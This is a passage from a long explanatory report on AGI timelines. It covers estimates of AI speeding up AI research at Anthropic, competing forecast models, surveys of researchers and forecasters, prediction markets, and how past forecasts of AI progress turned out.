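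The current speed-up from AI is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up. Using 1.2 in the formula moves the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder to about May 2029, and using 4 moves it to about September 2027.

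The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors considered somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute required. They share the rest of the model, including its estimate of how fast effective compute will grow, so a mistake there would affect all three. The authors themselves still disagreed considerably about the Automated Coder:

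| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

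The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other ways of analysing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models to tests more than Anthropic does.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at the current pace, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This guess matters most for the feedback loop, but it is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted material that it said could help competitors. Even full publication might not settle the matter,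 since METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. If training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Under the square-root formula for research effort, tripling effort through labor alone requires nine times the labor.

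Cotra allows for uncertainty in both steps and gets a range of roughly four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about 12. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, since Cotra's answer depends on an assumed formula and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions.

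The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

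### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. In August, even the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

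They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the level of automation across Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
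| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing because very few simulations passed the filter, and those that did had unusual settings that also made later progress fast. Filtering simulations is a sound way to learn from a surprise if the model's equations are right, but a surprise this large suggests that they may not be. When the filter also required a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

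The other methods are simpler, but most rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself. A mistake in METR's estimate, or something unusual about Anthropic, would therefore affect several of the dates.

The authors could not firmly explain why their model had been wrong. They may have overcorrected the AI 2027 model when they greatly reduced its estimate of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding. METR now thinks this help is large. But if METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, the December 2025 model may have been closer to the truth than the November revision.

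### A single gain from reinforcement learning

The blogger nostalgebraist explains the same data without a feedback loop. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he argued that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Each company's models seem to have sped up once. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the best models to be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

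On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning gave Anthropic the gain it had already given OpenAI. This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against this explanation.

The public data also fit a mixture of a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it matched a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump alone cannot explain the whole pattern, but including it lowers the estimate of the lasting acceleration.

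OpenAI's next models could help show which explanation is right. If coding agents drive the acceleration, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time, because it also has capable agents. If Anthropic only caught up, both companies should continue at about their present pace.

Nostalgebraist's explanation weakens the case for runaway progress more than the case for early dates. Lifland and colleagues' straight-line extension of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027. Davidson, who works on the theory of these feedback loops, takes a middle position. He considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that it will.

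### Erdil's case for 2045

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that the loop will not matter until much later. In April 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, put the median date for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. Remote work means jobs that people can do from home, so this target is close to AGI, but reaching it also requires people to use the systems. On the Dwarkesh podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also gave dates of 2045 or later, although they had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

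Erdil's first premise is that economic trends do not point to a date within a few years. He estimated that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year and assumed AI would need that much revenue to replace them. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and at most twice, after inflation, in the following 25 years.

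AI revenue growth had not slowed by early 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This is only weak evidence against Erdil's premise, because Todd's figures cover AI companies rather than Nvidia, the last figure covers only a few months, and the internet companies also grew quickly for a decade before they slowed.

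The second premise is that AI research will not enter a runaway feedback loop on its own. Erdil argued that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI will not automate it much earlier than the rest. He also expected shortages of experimental compute and data to stop a loop based on software alone, and pointed out that many algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

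Anthropic's acceleration is far less than tenfold, so it does not refute that forecast. But Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right, that expectation has already proved wrong at one company. Davidson says METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. The findings do not test the milder view that compute will limit the acceleration to several times today's pace, or establish how much progress depends on ever larger training runs.

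The evidence is mixed on whether research is as hard to automate as other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while its author had expected about four times. AI has therefore advanced much further in coding than in some other work, as people who expect an early feedback loop had argued. But Epoch AI's staff found that the best models of late 2026 still had poor research judgment, and a company cannot automate its researchers until that improves.

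Erdil's third premise concerns the cost of running AI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil estimated that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the work done by AI agents. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks that human brains do well. AI would then need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaced. If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, all human brains perform nearly 10^25 FLOP a second. Nvidia's data-center chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP a second at the end of 2024, the equivalent of four million brains. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy 10^26 FLOP a second.

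This premise has held up best, although the date it gives is rough. METR's time-horizon measurements show agents working only several times faster than people, as Erdil's account suggests. But 10^26 is ten times the total for all human brains, and remote workers are only a fraction of humanity. By Erdil's comparison, AI could have enough computing power well before 2045, unless companies spend much less than $10 trillion a year or AI uses computation much less efficiently than brains do. The premise also limits the number of AI workers the world can run at first more than the date when one of them can do the work. A few million AI researchers would greatly expand AI research, even though they would be a small part of the world's workforce.

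### Dates that assume nobody slows down

For its dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The group would welcome a deliberate slowdown, however, and in November it called for a pause across the industry.

A small slowdown may hardly change when general AI arrives. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect would be small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay and can use much of what it learns when training starts, and because its competitors have not stopped.

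A larger effect would require several companies to hold back together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to go further. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but sees drawbacks in using loss to set the limits. Under such an agreement, the date of AGI would depend partly on how quickly researchers learn to monitor AI, which none of these models predicts.

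## What researchers and forecasters say when asked

Even the most detailed models of AI research depend on the modelers' guesses at several points. Other researchers instead ask many people when they expect general AI to arrive. Researchers have run such surveys since the early 1970s, with larger samples and more careful questions each time, but the answers still depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

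### Fifty years of surveys

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported one of the first polls in 1973. The year before, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI had estimated how long it would take a machine to show adult human-level intelligence. The median answer was 50 years, or about 2022, but this figure is rough because the poll offered no choice between 20 and 50 years.

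In 2012 and 2013, 170 people answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, and their median estimate was 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that only 29 of them were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Specialists in AGI were the most eager to reply, and they may have chosen that work because they expected early success. Still, the medians of the survey's four groups all fell between 2040 and 2050, so this bias probably moved the overall date by ten years at most.

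The surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts reduce this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted took part, or about 21%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Two more rounds followed, with nearly the same questions:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labor by |
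|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from four more publication venues in addition to the original two, and those from the new venues gave similar answers. They also found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. These checks are reassuring, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more likely to reply.

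The expected date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier in the 15 months or so to October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. The same surveys covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven of them moved later. The difference is partly because a task that people expect within five years cannot move 13 years closer. But it also suggests that researchers changed their general outlook more than their views about particular abilities.

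Respondents disagreed widely about when HLMI would arrive, and many did not seem to know it. About 15% of the answers put an even chance of HLMI seven years away or less, and another 15% put it 50 years away or more. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot". Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

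AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method mentions a fourth round in 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 authors took part that December, and that their median date for AI solving a mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The 2023 survey had given 2050 for a similar achievement, so on this question at least, another year of progress did not make researchers expect an earlier date. The date usually quoted for HLMI is still 2047, which comes from answers given before reasoning models and today's coding agents existed.

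### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked about every date in two ways. Half of the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and named the year by which each would apply. The other half received three waiting times, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. The 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) among people who named years and 2057 (34 years away) among people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate.

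The effect is visible even before anyone fits curves to the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labor (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
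| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labor) | 50% | 10% |

People asked to name a year for HLMI typically gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, while people asked for probabilities typically gave it 30% over the same period. One possible reason is that people treat the numbers in a question as hints. Someone asked to name a year for 90% has to accept that HLMI becomes very likely at some point, whereas someone asked for its probability within 40 years can answer with a number below 90%.

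The estimate also depends on how answers are combined. The mean number of years until an even chance of full automation was 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging people's probability curves.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, since jobs consist largely of tasks. Yet researchers in the 2023 survey put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI, and those in both earlier surveys put it more than 60 years after. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for labor, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this gap. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. The gap also appears whether people named years or gave probabilities.

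Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others may have allowed for wars or economic collapse, though only very long interruptions would add 69 years. They may also have been thinking of physical work, or of adoption instead of feasibility.

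Before giving a date for full automation, each respondent named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). These answers do not fit the idea about physical work very well. AI researchers apparently believe that work like their own will be among the hardest to automate.

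Thinking about the hardest job first could have pushed the date back, because full automation cannot come before the last job is automated. People who answered about HLMI did not have to look for the hardest task. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a question about a single difficult job also produced later dates than a question about all tasks. Respondents had already given dates for four occupations, including AI researcher. 80,000 Hours reports that the median chance they gave of automating that job by 2043 was 10%. The median chance of HLMI by the same year was 30%, although HLMI includes every task in AI research. Perhaps people picture a job as more than a list of tasks, or find it easier to imagine obstacles when they think about a particular worker.

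The date of 2116 also reflects few people's opinion. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average passes 50% in 2116 because the group almost sure it will have happened slowly comes to outweigh the group almost sure it won't have.

Adamczewski found that writers have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the date for full automation of labor, and proposes combining the two. With a few other changes to the analysis, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Quoting only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, does mislead readers about what researchers believe. But if some respondents misread one of the questions, averaging the results keeps half of the error. The combined forecast also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, since the middle half gave chances ranging from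 1% to 60% by 2048.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly questions the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and compares their answers with those of the public. Because the same people answer each time, a change in their answers is more likely to mean they have changed their minds.

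In its eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast AGI, which the institute defined as an AI system on public sale that can outperform most professionals at non-physical work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI, which covers every task, including physical work.

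According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To include it, one has to find the year when the overall chance reaches 50%. The share of the conditional forecast needed is

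0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%

Experts give a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. In the same way, the overall chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

These conversions are approximate, because the panel's overall median depends on which answers came from the same people, and the medians of two separate questions do not show that. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 40%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median dates if it does are 2035, 2050 and 2080. The medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real survey. If the answers pair up in that order, the dates by which each panelist gives AGI a 50% chance overall are not before 2100, about 2057, and 2080, so the median is 2080. If the 40% panelist gave 2080 and the 100% panelist gave 2035, the median is about 2057.

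The institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, not when it would first exist. The date of agreement could be later, because a company might have such a system for years before selling it, and panelists could then argue at length about whether it outperformed professionals in every occupation. It could also be earlier, if the panel were persuaded too soon.

This kind of wording has already caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that panelists had been estimating what share of the panel would choose each description of progress. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to call progress rapid may personally see a higher or lower chance of it. The institute later corrected its summary.

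Other answers from the 2026 round are hard to reconcile with the AGI dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is roughly the standard for transformative AI. Their AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Experts may think AI can transform the world while still falling short of the AGI definition in a few occupations, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the others.

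They also gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Their conditional date for AGI is 20 years later. Even if METR's time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would double more than 30 times in that period. Eleven doublings are enough to go from a week of work to a whole career. The experts must therefore expect either that the trend will slow sharply or that other kinds of work, or the panel's agreement, will lag far behind software.

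### A tournament with teams and prizes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. They worked in teams and had incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions. They could hear objections and revise their answers until October 31, whereas a survey respondent may spend only a few minutes estimating a date.

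For one question, participants estimated when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person. It also had to answer questions from many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar, who reported the results with the institute, gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament, and months of discussion did not resolve their disagreement.

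The forecasters also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% around 2077, 17 years later than their date for the four tests. The same calculation for experts gives about 2056, ten years later than their own date for the tests. Bostrom might apply a stricter standard, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that people give later dates when someone has to recognize AGI.

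An unincentivized survey after the tournament shows how much the definition of AGI matters. The survey defined it as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that caused an equally profound change. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although their median date for the four tests was 2060. Experts gave it a 25% chance.

Experts in the same survey contradicted themselves. They gave a 16% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They gave only a 10% chance of such a year by 2100 when the question left out the label, although an event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The label may have led people to think about AI rather than economic growth. If so, even careful forecasters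 answer partly according to what a question brings to mind.

### Metaculus and Samotsvety

People can revise their answers on forecasting sites at any time, so these forecasts reflect news much faster than surveys do. Matthew Barnett (2020), who later worked on the Direct Approach, opened the best-known question about AGI on Metaculus in August 2020. About 1,900 people have since made forecasts on it.

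Metaculus requires one system to meet several criteria. The first, as reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and another involves robotics. 80,000 Hours treats the 2022 tournament as using the same definition, but the tournament's version had a video game criterion and no robotics, so the forecast dates are not strictly comparable.

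The median on Metaculus has moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| End of October 2022 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the prominent forecasters it tracks moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, as did Metaculus. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. In December, the forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* shifted by two weeks from one day to the next, so the exact month means little.

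Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and reputation, and according to AI Impacts, it gives some users' forecasts more weight than others. This works well for elections, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. But someone who expects AGI to take a long time may never see a result, since the question is scheduled to stay open until December 2199. Betting markets have the further problem that nobody could collect their winnings if human-level AI caused human extinction, which many people think it could.

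Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an exceptional record in competitions. On January 21, 2023, eight of them met and estimated when AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person who could consult experts. They were to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its letter. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The forecasters' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041, and six of the eight were 2039 or earlier.

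These forecasts were higher than the group's previous ones. Members had spent more time using new AI systems, and now relied less on base rates such as Davidson's and more on imagining how each year might go. They also thought AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan.

Samotsvety's average date was 19 years earlier than the median of the tournament's superforecasters, whose forecasts had closed less than three months before. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, which may explain part of the difference, and the definitions were not identical. Samotsvety also warns that members who considered AI important may have been more likely to take part. The group's forecasting record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that were settled within 12 months, so it is limited evidence that the group can forecast decades ahead.

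### Does knowing AI help?

Experts have not differed from others in a consistent direction, as one would expect if expertise led people towards the right date. In 2017 Walsh found that specialists in AI and robotics typically expected human-level machines decades later than non-specialists did. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave earlier dates than superforecasters. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI (2047 against 2050) and eight-hour software tasks (2028 against 2030). The public had become the most cautious group on the software tasks, with a median of 2037.

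Specialists also disagree among themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they see new systems before anyone else, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews cannot separate these explanations.

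In early 2025, the heads of AI companies gave the earliest dates for general AI, about two to five years away. They know the most about unreleased systems, but they also need to attract investors and staff. Published researchers generally have less to gain from an early date, but most are experts in one kind of algorithm, not in judging how fast the whole field is moving. Superforecasters have practice weighing evidence and assigning probabilities, but mostly on questions that resemble earlier ones.

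The accuracy of people's short-term forecasts does not yet show whose dates for HLMI are more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

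## How earlier predictions turned out

People have been forecasting AGI for so long that many forecasts have already failed, though none can yet be judged correct. The best-known failures, from the 1950s and 1960s, predicted AGI too early. In the past five years, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### The optimists of the 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

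Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced such quotations to their sources and found that writers often exaggerate how much hype there was. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. His claim was therefore weaker than a prediction of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. But he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

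The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. The same article claimed that a robot called Shakey could travel on the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved about 15 years later in 11 years, though the two predictions were for somewhat different machines.

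Other researchers were more cautious. In the 1972 poll that Michie reported, 42% of the computer scientists thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away. The rest predicted 50 years or less, which was too early.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave probabilities, he used the year by which they thought human-level AI was 50% likely.

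According to a popular theory called the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a breakthrough will come just in time to save their own lives. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who expected people to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates they predicted fell around their seventieth birthdays. Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory on 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were scattered evenly over 60 years, about 18% would fall in a window that wide, so these predictions don't support the theory.

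The predictions better fit the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast. A date in that range makes the work seem relevant, but forecasters are unlikely to have to answer for it during their careers.

The paper is best known for its finding that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column they used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

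| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the data are sparse and don't show which group is right.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these, like the others, clustered about 20 years ahead. They took this as a warning about the newer predictions. However, only fairly short forecasts could have failed by 2012. A 1965 prediction that AI would take a century still hasn't failed. Until AGI arrives, a predicted date can fail only by being too early, so a list of failed dates will suggest that forecasters are too optimistic even if most are too pessimistic.

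The predicted dates for AI moved later as time passed, which suggests the predictions were unreliable. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI about equally far in the future. The six predictions made before 1980 were an exception, as they were all for less than the overall median of 30 years.

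### Milestones that arrived early

Forecasts of smaller achievements can turn out too early or too late, so they are a fairer test of whether forecasters lean one way. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the predictions that AI researchers made in Grace's surveys about 32 narrower tasks. By 2023, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. Those surveyed in 2022 were too late on all nine tasks that AI had managed. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had beaten top players in 2019. They expected another five tasks to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT did them about three months later.

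Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same number whenever they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the expected date for a typical task was three years later in the second than in the first. If this explanation is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because their usual number happened to be close.

Experienced forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. Sarma and colleagues report that in a follow-up contest, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did best, while superforecasters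 on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

The largest study of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned what AI could do, and participants had thought the actual results unlikely:

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
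|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved.

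### The forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts for 2026 looked too low within weeks. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel opened its survey on April 20, the best 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Asked what the best would be by the end of the year, experts gave a median answer of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

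Cotra had a similar experience with the 50% time horizon. On January 14 the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. She predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

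That correction may have been too large. METR's November update suggests a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. This is well above her January median but well below her March guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

In October, Todd scored his own and several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were higher than most people's. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes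 equations.

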